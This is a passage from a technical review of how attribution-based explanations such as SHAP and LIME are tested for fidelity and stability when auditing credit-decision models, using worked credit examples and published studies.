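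*AttributionLab* (2023) gives up realism and uses only synthetic data and networks, so that the right answer is certain. It acknowledges that this setup may look primitive next to real data and trained networks, but defends it as a laboratory for testing methods before deployment. That defence is reasonable if the tests are used to reject methods. A method that misses the only reason for a model's output is unlikely to find one reason among thirty, but finding it shows only that the method works in the easiest case.

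### Cues that nobody suspects

In these tests the researcher knows what to look for, but an auditor often does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations reveal a misleading cue that the user has no reason to suspect, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their training images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to one class.

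They left the labels alone and tested for reliance by adding the cue to images that the model had put in other classes. If more than 85 per cent switched to the cue's class, the model counted as reliant. If fewer than 10 per cent switched for each of the cues, it counted as clean. This test shows that a reliant model uses the cue, but not that it uses only the cue.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps of pixel importance with a correct map that highlights only the cue, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score below 0.1. On tagged dog photographs, maps from four attribution methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for reliant models and between 0.73 and 0.81 for clean models. With plain gradients, the clean model's map was more similar to the tag-only map (0.76) than the reliant model's was (0.71). An auditor could not have told from either map whether the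 model used the tag. None of the methods reliably found the blur.

When the user does not suspect the tag, the images they inspect may not contain it, in which case no map of them can highlight it. The user would then have to notice something else odd about a reliant model's maps. For three of the four methods, the maps of reliant and clean models did differ on untagged images, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods fail at this task, which seems right for a user who has no clean model to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) holds instead that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing explainers of every type.

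A detectable difference between maps is useful only if people notice it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. They told only some participants about possible cues. Among those who weren't told, the median rating for models that relied on such cues was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, and 4 with predictions only. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who were told, only one kind of explanation brought the median down to 2. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user defines, so someone has to think of the cue first.

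The study covers only images. In a table of loan applications, an unsuspected cue is easier to find if it has its own column, because an attribution lists every column by name. The attribution does not list cues that are patterns across columns, such as which fields an applicant left blank.

### Explanation tools on real credit data

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested explanation tools on models much closer to those lenders use. Stanford's business school and FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, ran the study jointly. The researchers trained models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Two simple models used 44 features and two complex ones used all 652, and some of the participating companies added their own models. Five companies and the research team then used their tools to name four reasons for each of 3,000 refusals. An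 applicant counted as refused if a baseline model estimated the risk of default at above 10 per cent.

Nobody planted a reason here, and Blattner and Spiess state that they cannot confirm which features were most important. They could only compare the tools with each other and with random or closely correlated features, using two tests. The first checks whether the model accepts another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should rarely accept such an applicant. The second test changes the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and records how far the predicted risk falls.

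| How the tool chose four reasons (complex models) | Matching applicants accepted (lower is better) | Average change in predicted risk | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (4 tools) | 4% (range 3–6%) | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% (range 20–42%) | +1 point | 3% |
| Four random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The LIME tools did little better than chance, and one did worse. Two other tools used SHAP but ranked features by size regardless of sign, which can present a fact that helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. For one of these two tools, the model accepted 24 per cent of the matching applicants. An auditor who knew only that a lender "uses SHAP" would therefore know little about the quality of its notices. The differences between tools were smaller on the simple models.

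The matching test is similar to sufficiency, and its result also depends on which applicants are compared. In the credit model, with the cut-off at 6, three other kinds of applicant match the denied one on delinquency and inquiries, and the lender approves all three. Three also match on history and utilisation, and the lender approves only one of them. The list of history and utilisation therefore does better on the matching test, whereas delinquency and inquiries did better on sufficiency when measured against the spotless reference applicant.

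Real applicants who match on four features also tend to match on related ones, so a list of proxies could pass the first test. The second test guards against this. In every complex model, changing the features with the largest positive SHAP values lowered the predicted risk more than changing their closest correlates did. For LIME, this was true in just over half of the comparisons. Even with the best tool, the changes led to approval for only 15 per cent of applicants, partly because four features out of hundreds rarely determine the decision.

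### The impossibility theorems

Better tools might be expected to close these gaps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some questions no improvement within a large family of methods will help. The family has two properties. An attribution method is complete if its numbers always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a chosen baseline:

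Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[ *f*(*X*) ]

The baseline may be a single reference input. Some models are a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. A method is linear if, on every such model, it gives each feature the same number it would give if that feature's curve were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

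Suppose utilisation contributes to the score through its own curve. The reference applicant is at 10 per cent and the denied applicant at 80. At lender A, the contribution rises steadily from 0 at 10 per cent to 4 at 80. At lender B, it rises from 0 at 10 per cent to 6 at 60, then falls to 4 at 80. Linearity means only this curve affects utilisation's number, and completeness then fixes that number at 4 − 0 = 4 for both lenders. But if the denied applicant pays down the card to 70 per cent, the contribution falls to about 3.4 at lender A and rises to 5 at lender B, so nobody can tell from the 4 whether paying down a little would help.

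Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any number and any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant, under two assumptions. The feature must take a range of values, with some of the baseline lying outside the applicant's neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include ones that bend away from the applicant in simple ways, as neural networks of ordinary size can. The theorem does not cover the four-factor credit model, because a yes-or-no feature has no neighbouring values.

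The phrase "random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Take any rule that turns an attribution into a verdict on whether paying down helps. Its specificity is its lowest chance of being right among all possible models where paying down helps, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance among all those where it hurts. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and a rule that always answers "hurts" scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. No rule that uses only a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better scores than these. This limit applies to the worst case, so it does not mean Shapley values mislead people half the time in practice.

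Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on five tables of data, one of them about credit approval, and three image collections. They used explanation methods to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature by up to a tenth of its range would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

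LIME beat SHAP in these experiments but lost badly to it in Blattner and Spiess's. The two studies differ in many ways, but the difference in their questions could alone produce such a reversal, because Bilodeau and colleagues asked about small changes, and LIME also beat SHAP on questions about small changes in the test on home-equity credit lines.

### Asking the model directly

The theorems limit what anyone can infer from an attribution alone. An auditor with query access can distinguish lender A from lender B with one query, by resubmitting the denied applicant's application with utilisation set to 70 per cent.

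To find out whether a model responds to a feature at all, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying it at *n* random points nearby and reporting a dependence if the output changes. A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm. If a real dependence moves the output by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, and the output never changes faster than *L* per unit, the chance of catching it is

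1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries detect the dependence 92 per cent of the time. For ten features that may act in combination, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90 per cent, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. The auditor also has to know *L*, and has no guarantee that an opaque model's output doesn't jump. Direct testing works best for a narrow question about one or two features.

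Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the theorem does not cover every class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that no such result could, since most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. Lenders also often restrict their models. One company in Blattner and Spiess's study required its model's output to move in only one direction as each of 187 features increased, which would rule out lender B's curve. Even with that restriction, the curve could be flat between 70 and 80 per cent, so the attribution of 4 would not show that paying down a little helps.

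The other defence is that the theorem evaluates Shapley values for a purpose they do not serve. Utilisation accounts for 4 points of the difference between the denied applicant and the reference at both lenders, so the attribution is accurate and the error comes from reading it as advice. This defence works for a notice that only gives reasons, but it fails if the lender or the applicant uses the notice to decide what to change.

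Apart from the commercial tools, nearly all the methods in these experiments date from 2019 or earlier, so the results don't show how well newer ones perform. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a theoretical limit by proving that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated and equally good models rank them differently. It proposes averaging attributions over an ensemble of models, which treats tied features more evenly, but the average may not describe the particular model a lender uses.

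### An error rate for the method

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of any explanation method on models known to use certain features before applying it to the real model. An auditor should ask for the error rate from this run, measured on models of the same type as the lender's, with similar data and the same method settings, because an auditor can learn little about how well the method works on loan applications from its error rate on bird photographs.

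Some test models should contain the kinds of reason the audit is looking for, including products like H·U and features with close correlates, and others should contain no planted reason. The auditor then needs to know how often the method misses a planted reason and how often it reports one that the model does not use. If the method finds the planted reason in all of 30 independently built test models, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it misses the reason in no more than about 10 per cent of models of that kind.

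False alarms matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose a method detects 90 per cent of the models that use a forbidden feature and wrongly flags 20 per cent of those that do not. If 10 of 100 lenders' models use the feature, the method flags 9 of them and 18 of the other 90, so two-thirds of its flags are false. The auditor should follow up each flag by changing the feature directly and querying the model.

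Zhou and colleagues' procedure replaces the true answers with random ones, so an auditor with the lender's real applications can plant reasons without any repayment records. The auditor also needs to know what type of model to build, which is disclosed only at Level 7 of the ladder of access. A lender that will not disclose this could run the test itself and give the auditor the test models to check the count.

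## Measuring whether an explanation is stable

An explanation is stable if it changes little when something that should not matter changes. An auditor can check this without building test models, by explaining the same refusal twice and comparing the results. A lender would struggle to defend its notices if two identical applicants received different reasons because a computer drew different random numbers. Researchers have tested stability under five kinds of change.

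| What the auditor changes | What stays the same | Least access required |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | Model, applicant, method and settings | Queries |
| The input, slightly | Model, method, settings and seed | Queries |
| The method's settings | Model, applicant and method | Queries |
| The explanation method | Model and applicant | Queries |
| The model, by retraining it or altering its parameters | Applicant, method, settings and seed | Power to change or retrain the model |

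Koshiyama and colleagues place the stability of explanations at Level 5. They have in mind an auditor who alters the model and observes how its judgements and explanations respond. Only the last of the five tests needs that access. Some of the other four work better with real applications, but none requires them.

### Changing only the random seed

One way to estimate Shapley values is to average over a random sample of the orders in which the factors can switch to the denied applicant's values. In any one order, the short history adds 4 points if it comes after the high utilisation and 0 if it comes before. The two cases are equally likely, and utilisation adds whatever history does not, so together they always add 4. Delinquency and inquiries always add 3 and 2.5. If history comes after utilisation in *k* of *n* random orders, the estimates are

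history = 4*k*/*n*, utilisation = 4(*n* − *k*)/*n*

The run produces the correct top two reasons, delinquency and inquiries, only if both estimates are below 2.5. With four orders, this requires *k* = 2, which happens in 6 of 16 equally likely cases (37.5 per cent). In every other run, history or utilisation replaces inquiries.

| Random orders per run | Standard deviation of history's estimate | Runs that name the correct top two |
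|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 37.5% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 74% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 99% |

Halving the noise takes four times as many orders. The four numbers add up to 9.5 in every run, so an auditor who checked only the total would not notice the noise. Antithetic sampling, which pairs each random order with its reverse, works much better here. History comes after utilisation in one of the two orders, so a single pair gives both factors their correct 2 points. The method is exact whenever features interact only in pairs, but products of three or more features can still leave noise.

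The number of reruns also affects how confident the auditor can be that an explanation is stable. If five runs all produce the same two reasons for an applicant's result, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 45 per cent of runs would produce different ones. Thirty matching runs lower this limit to about 10 per cent.

### Measuring the difference between runs

The simplest measure is the variance of each feature's number over the reruns. With four orders per run, the variance is 1 for history and utilisation and 0 for delinquency and inquiries, so the auditor can see that only the first two are noisy. Other measures compare runs in pairs. For history, utilisation, delinquency and inquiries, in that order, two runs of the credit model can give results as different as (0, 4, 3, 2.5) and (4, 0, 3, 2.5).

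| Measure | Definition | Value for these two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Square root of the summed squared differences | 5.7 |
| Top-2 overlap | Share of the two leading features that the runs have in common | 0.5 |
| Top-2 Jaccard distance | 1 − (features on both lists / features on either list) | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman's) | 1 − 6·Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference in a feature's rank and *n* the number of features | −0.8 |

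The overlap looks moderate because delinquency is on both lists. The rank correlation is close to its minimum of −1 because history and utilisation have swapped first and last place. The overlap is more relevant for a notice that lists two reasons.

LIME draws new variants of the applicant on every run, so its explanation can change from one run to the next. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two indices of stability, both ranging from 0 to 100. The variables stability index (VSI) is the average overlap between the feature lists from two runs. For the coefficients stability index (CSI), the auditor calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for each feature's weight in every run. The index is the percentage of pairs of runs in which a feature's two intervals overlap, averaged over the features.

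Both indices can overstate stability. The VSI would be about 67 for the credit model's Shapley values with four orders per run, even though two runs give the same pair of reasons only a third of the time. The CSI has a more basic weakness, which is that noisier weights have wider intervals. If the intervals correctly reflect the sampling error, two of them overlap more than 99 per cent of the time, however noisy the weights are. A low CSI therefore mainly indicates that the weights vary more than the intervals allow for.

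Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a credit model built from 56,311 records pooled from several Italian financial institutions. They kept only the 20 most important features, because with 100 features LIME could not separate the important from the irrelevant. They explained the prediction for one good borrower ten times, with seven features in each explanation. With well-chosen settings, the runs agreed, and the leading reasons were the borrower's credit bureau score and the absence of unpaid instalments in the past year. With a badly chosen width and penalty on large weights, every run gave a different formula. Computing both indices took about ten seconds on a laptop. Visani and colleagues add that even a stable LIME explanation may approximate the model poorly.

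Seed noise also affects SHAP on real data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained predictions on four public data sets, two of them about credit. They kept the model and the case fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background cases, the real cases from which SHAP fills in missing features. This version of the test needs input access. For one type of neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a ten-feature data set about borrowers, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. A better way of choosing the background cases reduced this to 32 per cent. On two much smaller data sets, the same feature came first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs.

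Hwang and colleagues also show that the choice of measure matters. They compared the disagreement between runs with reference levels from simulations, such as the difference between two random disturbances of one ranking. For the same network, the three leading features differed by more than the reference level in 24 to 49 per cent of comparisons, depending on the data set. When disagreement was measured by straight-line distance, almost none of the comparisons exceeded the reference level. These findings are compatible because a small change in the numbers can reorder features whose attributions are nearly equal. The result for the leading feature is the stronger evidence because it uses no reference level, and reference levels depend on assumptions about how rankings vary.

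Rerunning only the uncertain cases can miss unstable explanations. Hwang and colleagues found that even very confident predictions could have unstable rankings, and on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several kinds of model gave less stable rankings for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

### Changing the input slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Their measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

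*L*(*x*) = max ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖, over all *x*′ within a distance ε of *x*

Here *e*(*x*) is the explanation for input *x*, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. For features that cannot change by tiny amounts, the comparison covers only real cases within ε of *x*, which requires input access. Yeh and colleagues, who devised the infidelity score, use a simpler measure called maximum sensitivity. It is the largest value of ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ within a given radius of *x*, without the division.

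To search for the largest change, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola computed up to 40 explanations per case for LIME and SHAP and up to 200 for faster methods. They found that most methods were unstable, and that methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than those that use gradients. In one photograph, an almost invisible change lowered the predicted probability of "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different map of important pixels.

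For methods that use random numbers, the auditor should keep the seed fixed during this test. Two LIME runs with different seeds give different explanations for the same applicant, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance gives a huge *L* even if the change in the input has no effect.

A correct explanation can also produce a large value. Suppose the lender counts utilisation above 70 per cent as high, and the denied applicant is at 71. At 69 per cent the score would fall from 9.5 to 5.5, and the correct Shapley values of both history and utilisation would fall from 2 to 0, although the credit history is as short as before. The maximum sensitivity is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, for any radius that reaches across the threshold. *L* is 1.4 per percentage point for this pair of inputs and grows without limit as the two inputs approach 70 from opposite sides. An explanation that gave every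 applicant the same reasons would score 0, the best possible score, on both measures.

With the cut-off at 5, the lender refuses this applicant at both 71 and 69 per cent. An auditor who saw only the decisions might conclude that the reasons had changed without good cause. It therefore helps to report the change in the model's score alongside the change in the explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence, including erratic ones, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon it models may need explanations that are more stable than the model. An audit of a lender's decisions is closer to debugging, because if the lender's score jumps at 70 per cent, an explanation that smooths over the jump hides information the applicant could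 use.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, considers this kind of instability an uncorrectable result of approximating a complex model with a simpler surrogate. The credit model is a counterexample in two ways. Exact Shapley values jump at the threshold even though they involve no surrogate. A global surrogate does approximate the model, but it cannot change with the input because it is the same for every applicant.

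### Changing the settings or the method

Earlier sections showed that the main reason for the refusal depends on LIME's width and on the reference applicant. An auditor can test how stable the explanation is by trying every setting that someone could reasonably defend. History and utilisation each get between 2 and 4 points across all widths. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting the ranking at one width, because no factor is among the top two at every width.

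Some settings make an explanation more stable only by making it less specific. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a theorem about two methods that average over random noise around the input, SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME called C-LIME. For each unit of change in the input, the explanation changes by at most

*G* / (2σ)

where *G* is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the width of the noise. Doubling the noise therefore halves the limit.

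Averaging makes explanations less accurate near the 70 per cent threshold. Suppose a method averages the lender's score over random changes in utilisation with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The product H·U then adds an average of about 2.2 points for an applicant at 71 per cent and 1.8 for one at 69. The true figures are 4 and 0, so the averaged explanation is very stable but wrong for both applicants. *OptiLIME* (2020), a follow-up by three of the researchers behind the LIME indices, tries to avoid this by looking for the most stable settings that still give a relevant local explanation. It measures local fit with R², separately from the stability indices.

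Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced SHAP's random background cases with the averages of clusters of similar cases. Reruns then agreed much more closely. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data by more than the reference level in 89 per cent of comparisons. With random samples, the figure was 6 per cent. Hwang and colleagues note that the cluster averages define a different comparison, so the resulting values are not necessarily wrong. But an auditor who wanted a comparison with all the lender's applicants would get the same misleading list of features on every run.

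Different explanation methods often disagree as well. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 84 per cent of data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The problem is therefore common among practitioners, but this figure does not measure how often two methods disagree about a given decision. One of the paper's measures of agreement, sign agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that appear in both explanations with the same direction of effect.

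In the credit model, the removal test and the Shapley values have a sign agreement of 0 for the top two features and a rank correlation of −0.78, although neither explanation is false. The Shapley values agree perfectly with the test that adds each factor to the reference applicant, since both put delinquency and inquiries first. This agreement does not help an applicant who wants to know which single change would lower the score most.

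Disagreement between methods is therefore weak evidence of error, but it can show that factors interact in the model. If the lender's model just added up separate points for each factor, removing a factor, adding it and calculating its Shapley value would all give the same number. The removal total is 13.5 and the addition total is 5.5, so some factors interact, and a few more queries can show which ones.

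### Altering or retraining the model

An auditor who can change the model's parameters could test how much an explanation depends on one of them by raising the 4 in the credit formula step by step. The Shapley values of history and utilisation are each half this number, so they overtake inquiries once it exceeds 5 and delinquency once it exceeds 6. A rise of just over 25 per cent would change the reasons on the notice. The new reasons would be correct for the altered model, so the test measures how close the original ranking was to changing, not whether it was wrong.

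Retraining can have a larger effect. If history and utilisation always go together in the lender's data, two training runs could produce the two formulas that tied as surrogates, 4·H + 3·D + 2.5·Q and 4·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q. The main reason for the refusal would then be history in one model and utilisation in the other. Each explanation would be accurate for its own model, so improving the explanation method would not make them agree.

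Brunet, Anderson and Zemel measured how often this happens on two credit data sets and one about car insurance in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022). For each data set, they formed two groups of models with nearly equal performance. One group contained 100 neural networks that differed only in the random seed for training, and the other contained the best 36 of 1,224 models of various types and settings. They calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people using the same random samples for every model, so the differences between models do not come from sampling noise.

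| Data set | Top 3 disagree, new seed only | Top 3 disagree, best models of any type | Contradiction in top 5, new seed only | Contradiction in top 5, best models of any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51% | 79% | 9% | 55% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36% | 60% | 10% | 29% |
| Safe Driver (insurance) | 43% | 77% | 0.6% | 24% |

The figures are averages over pairs of models. Two explanations "disagree" if they differ in even one feature or direction, which is a strict standard. They contradict each other if at least one leading feature raised the person's risk in one model and lowered it in the other. Contradictions are more serious for applicants, who might learn that their existing credit lines counted against them when an equally good model would have counted them in their favour.

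Brunet and colleagues explain the role of correlated features with a weighted sum. If the features are independent, and the lender accepts any model whose error is within ε of the best, the weight of feature *j* can lie anywhere in an interval of width

2·√( ε / (average of *x*ⱼ² + α) )

where *x*ⱼ is the feature's value and α is a penalty on large weights. The interval becomes wider if the feature is correlated with another. When it includes 0, two acceptable models can give the feature opposite signs.

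Models can agree on a prediction but explain it differently. On two of the three data sets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much the models' predictions for a person varied and how much their explanations varied. On the third, Give Me Some Credit, the relationship was weak to moderate. An auditor therefore cannot find the applicants with unstable explanations by looking for those whose predictions vary.

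Hwang and colleagues compared how much SHAP explanations change when the model is retrained with how much they change when different background cases are randomly chosen. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller data sets, and the choice of background cases caused more on the larger ones. A lender with plenty of data could therefore improve stability most by first increasing the number of background cases, which requires only more computing time. That time can be long, since explaining 9,000 borrowers once took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

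Another proposal is to combine several equally good models, as in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023). Averaging the two retrained credit models gives 2·H + 2·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q, so history and utilisation get 2 points each. This explanation is accurate only if the lender uses the averaged model to make its decisions.

Koshiyama and colleagues think an auditor at Level 5 can in practice retrain the model under certain assumptions, though without knowing the lender's real training objective. An auditor limited to queries could make the comparison only if the lender provided several trained versions. The results matter most when a lender retrains often. Brunet and colleagues warn that without some guarantee of how long a model will stay in use, its explanations may have little value for applicants or even harm them.

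### Merging stability and accuracy into one score

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine both properties in a "Trust Score". They tested it on models that predict four levels of chronic malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. The score for an input *x* is

*T* = α·*R* + β·*F*, with α + β = 1

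where *R* measures stability, *F* is meant to measure accuracy, and both weights are normally 0.5. To obtain *R*, they add random noise to the input, convert the old and new attributions into shares that add up to 1, and subtract the average difference between the shares from 1. The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical shares. To obtain *F*, they replace the *k* highest-ranked features with their averages and calculate

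*F*ₖ = 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k*)| / |*f*(*x*)|

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. They then average the results for several values of *k*.

This formula gives higher scores to less accurate explanations. If removing the top features does not change the model's output, *F* is 1, its highest value. In the credit model, removing history and delinquency gives an *F* of 0.26. Removing history and utilisation, the pair that lowers the model's score least, gives 0.58. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a high *F* as a sign that the features matter, which is the reverse of what the formula measures. The formula is unlikely to be a misprint, because their reported values mostly fall as they remove more features, as it implies.

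The mistake reverses the ranking of LIME and SHAP for their neural network. LIME has a Trust Score of 0.81 and SHAP 0.73. Replacing *F* with 1 − *F*, so that a larger change in the output raises an explanation's score, gives 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP.

Another problem is that some explanations were empty. In a model built from boosted decision trees, SHAP gave all 83 features a value of zero for some cases. These values cannot be converted into shares, so Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each one, which gives every feature an equal share. Any two empty explanations are then identical and count as perfectly stable. SHAP's *R* for this model was 0.978, the highest in the study. Ralinirina and colleagues say their framework detects uninformative explanations, but these were found because the calculation failed, and the repaired score counts them in SHAP's favor.

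The evidence is also limited. The data contain 253 records, only three in the best nutrition category, and the audit covered 30 test cases with ten noisy copies of each. Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and note that a drought is not a random disturbance of rainfall. They are right that accurate predictions do not guarantee good explanations, since the model with the empty explanations separated the categories almost perfectly.

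A merged score would hide problems even with a corrected formula for accuracy. An explanation that gives everyone the same reasons has an *R* of 1, so with equal weights its Trust Score is at least 0.5 even if the model uses none of those reasons. Correct Shapley values lose points whenever the noise moves an applicant across a threshold. For example, when utilisation falls from 71 to 69 per cent, the shares of the four factors change enough to reduce *R* to about 0.75 (with logarithms to base 2). Ralinirina and colleagues suggest giving stability more weight for non-technical staff, but this would favour the constant explanation even more for the people least likely to notice that it is wrong.

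## Checking explanations supplied by the model's owner

When the lender supplies the explanations, it also chooses the method, the settings and the random seed. It may prefer some reasons to others, because an applicant can use a refusal notice as evidence of discrimination. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues call this situation adversarial, in contrast to cooperative work such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. They conclude that explanations produced after the fact for an opaque model cannot serve their legal purpose when the provider and the recipient have conflicting interests.

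### The provider's free choices

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. The provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the data it compares the case with and the model itself. Many combinations are defensible, so the provider can select an explanation that suits it without breaking any rule. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same prediction about a person's income and got markedly different attributions. On a public data set of German borrowers, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Researchers have also made explanation tools report harmless reasons for models that discriminate, but a provider with this much choice may not need such manipulation.

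The lender has the same freedom with the credit model. Earlier, using three different reference applicants gave three different main reasons for the refusal: delinquency, history and utilisation. If the reference is a fourth applicant, who was approved and whose only problem is delinquency, the main reason becomes inquiries, with a Shapley value of 2.5, compared with 2 for history, 2 for utilisation and 0 for delinquency. The lender can therefore name any of the four factors as the main reason and support it with a correct calculation.

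When a lender refuses a loan, its interests plausibly conflict with the applicant's, though they don't always. If the reason was high credit utilisation, the lender gains little by hiding it from an applicant who could pay down a card and come back as a customer. But an auditor cannot tell in advance which lenders have something to hide.

The premise that no true explanation exists holds for claims about "the main reason" for a decision, but not for narrower claims. For example, "Without the inquiries, your score would be 2.5 points lower" is either true or false, and an auditor can check it with one query. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner can rule out methods that ignore the model, but they don't accept that one of two plausible explanations can be more correct. The auditor can avoid having to choose between plausible explanations by making the provider state what its explanation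 claims and what reference it uses for comparison.

A regulator could remove much of the provider's freedom by fixing the method, settings and reference in advance, but the provider would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes data set. The two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. On the German data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. This objection is weaker because each explanation may still be true of its own model. If the lender picks a model because its explanations look better, it still decides for the reasons given in those explanations. The harm is that it may have passed over an equally good model that treated some applicants differently.

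Their last argument is that checking whether an explanation fits the model requires queries, and an auditor who can query the model might as well test it directly for discrimination. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but an auditor checking whether the lender told applicants the truth still needs the explanations, since this requires comparing the notice with the model.

### Comparing explanations with one another

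An auditor can sometimes expose a bad explanation without querying the model, because it conflicts with the provider's other decisions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two checks for a sample of cases, each with a decision *f*(*x*) and an explanation *e*(*x*):

consistency at *x* = P( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*) )

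sufficiency at *x* = P( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*) also holds for *x*′ )

Consistency measures whether people who receive the same explanation get the same decision. Sufficiency measures whether everyone the explanation applies to gets the same decision, even if the provider gave some of them a different explanation. This differs from the earlier sufficiency score, which measured how far the model's output drops.

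Suppose the lender sends the notice "late payments and many inquiries" only to applicants with all four factors. It refuses all of them, so the notice has a consistency of 1. But the notice's description also fits three kinds of applicant whom the lender approves when the cut-off is 6. If all four kinds are equally common, the sufficiency is only 1/4.

Consistency is easy to achieve, because it only measures how well someone could guess the decision from the explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, since its numbers add up to the model's output minus a constant. Any attribution with the same total is also perfectly consistent, so a lender could invent the individual numbers and still pass a consistency check.

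To estimate either score, the auditor takes each case, finds the other cases that match it, and calculates the share with the same decision. A case without a match counts as 0. The estimate therefore depends on explanations recurring. If there are *K* different explanations, a sample of

*K* · (12/ε) · ln(3/ε)

cases keeps the average squared error below ε. For a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations and ε = 0.01, this is about 14 million cases. The guarantee is very cautious, though. In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment, 4,300 cases were enough for an estimate of 0.9, when the true value was 1.

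If every explanation is different, no sample is large enough to score an explainer reliably. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can give identical explanations on any finite sample even though one has perfect scores and the other scores 0.5. Unrounded SHAP values come close to this case. Their estimated consistency on Adult, a public data set about incomes, was 0.02 and rose to 0.95 after rounding. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the explanations are too detailed to compare. Standard wording makes explanations easier to compare, but even a notice that names four reasons from a list of twenty has 4,845 possible versions.

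Rules are easier to check because one rule can apply to many people. Dasgupta and colleagues compared two rules from Anchors for one person in the Adult data. The looser rule applied to 7,438 records, of which 95 per cent had the same prediction. The stricter rule applied to only 1,690 records, of which 98 per cent had the same prediction, so an auditor has fewer cases to test it on.

### Regions, local loss and locality

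Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg turn this trade-off between precision and coverage into theorems. As described earlier, they treat a local explanation as a region with a simple rule, here written *R*ₓ and *g*ₓ for case *x*. The local loss is the share of real cases in the region for which the rule gives the wrong decision:

*L*(*x*) = P( *g*ₓ(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′) | *x*′ in *R*ₓ )

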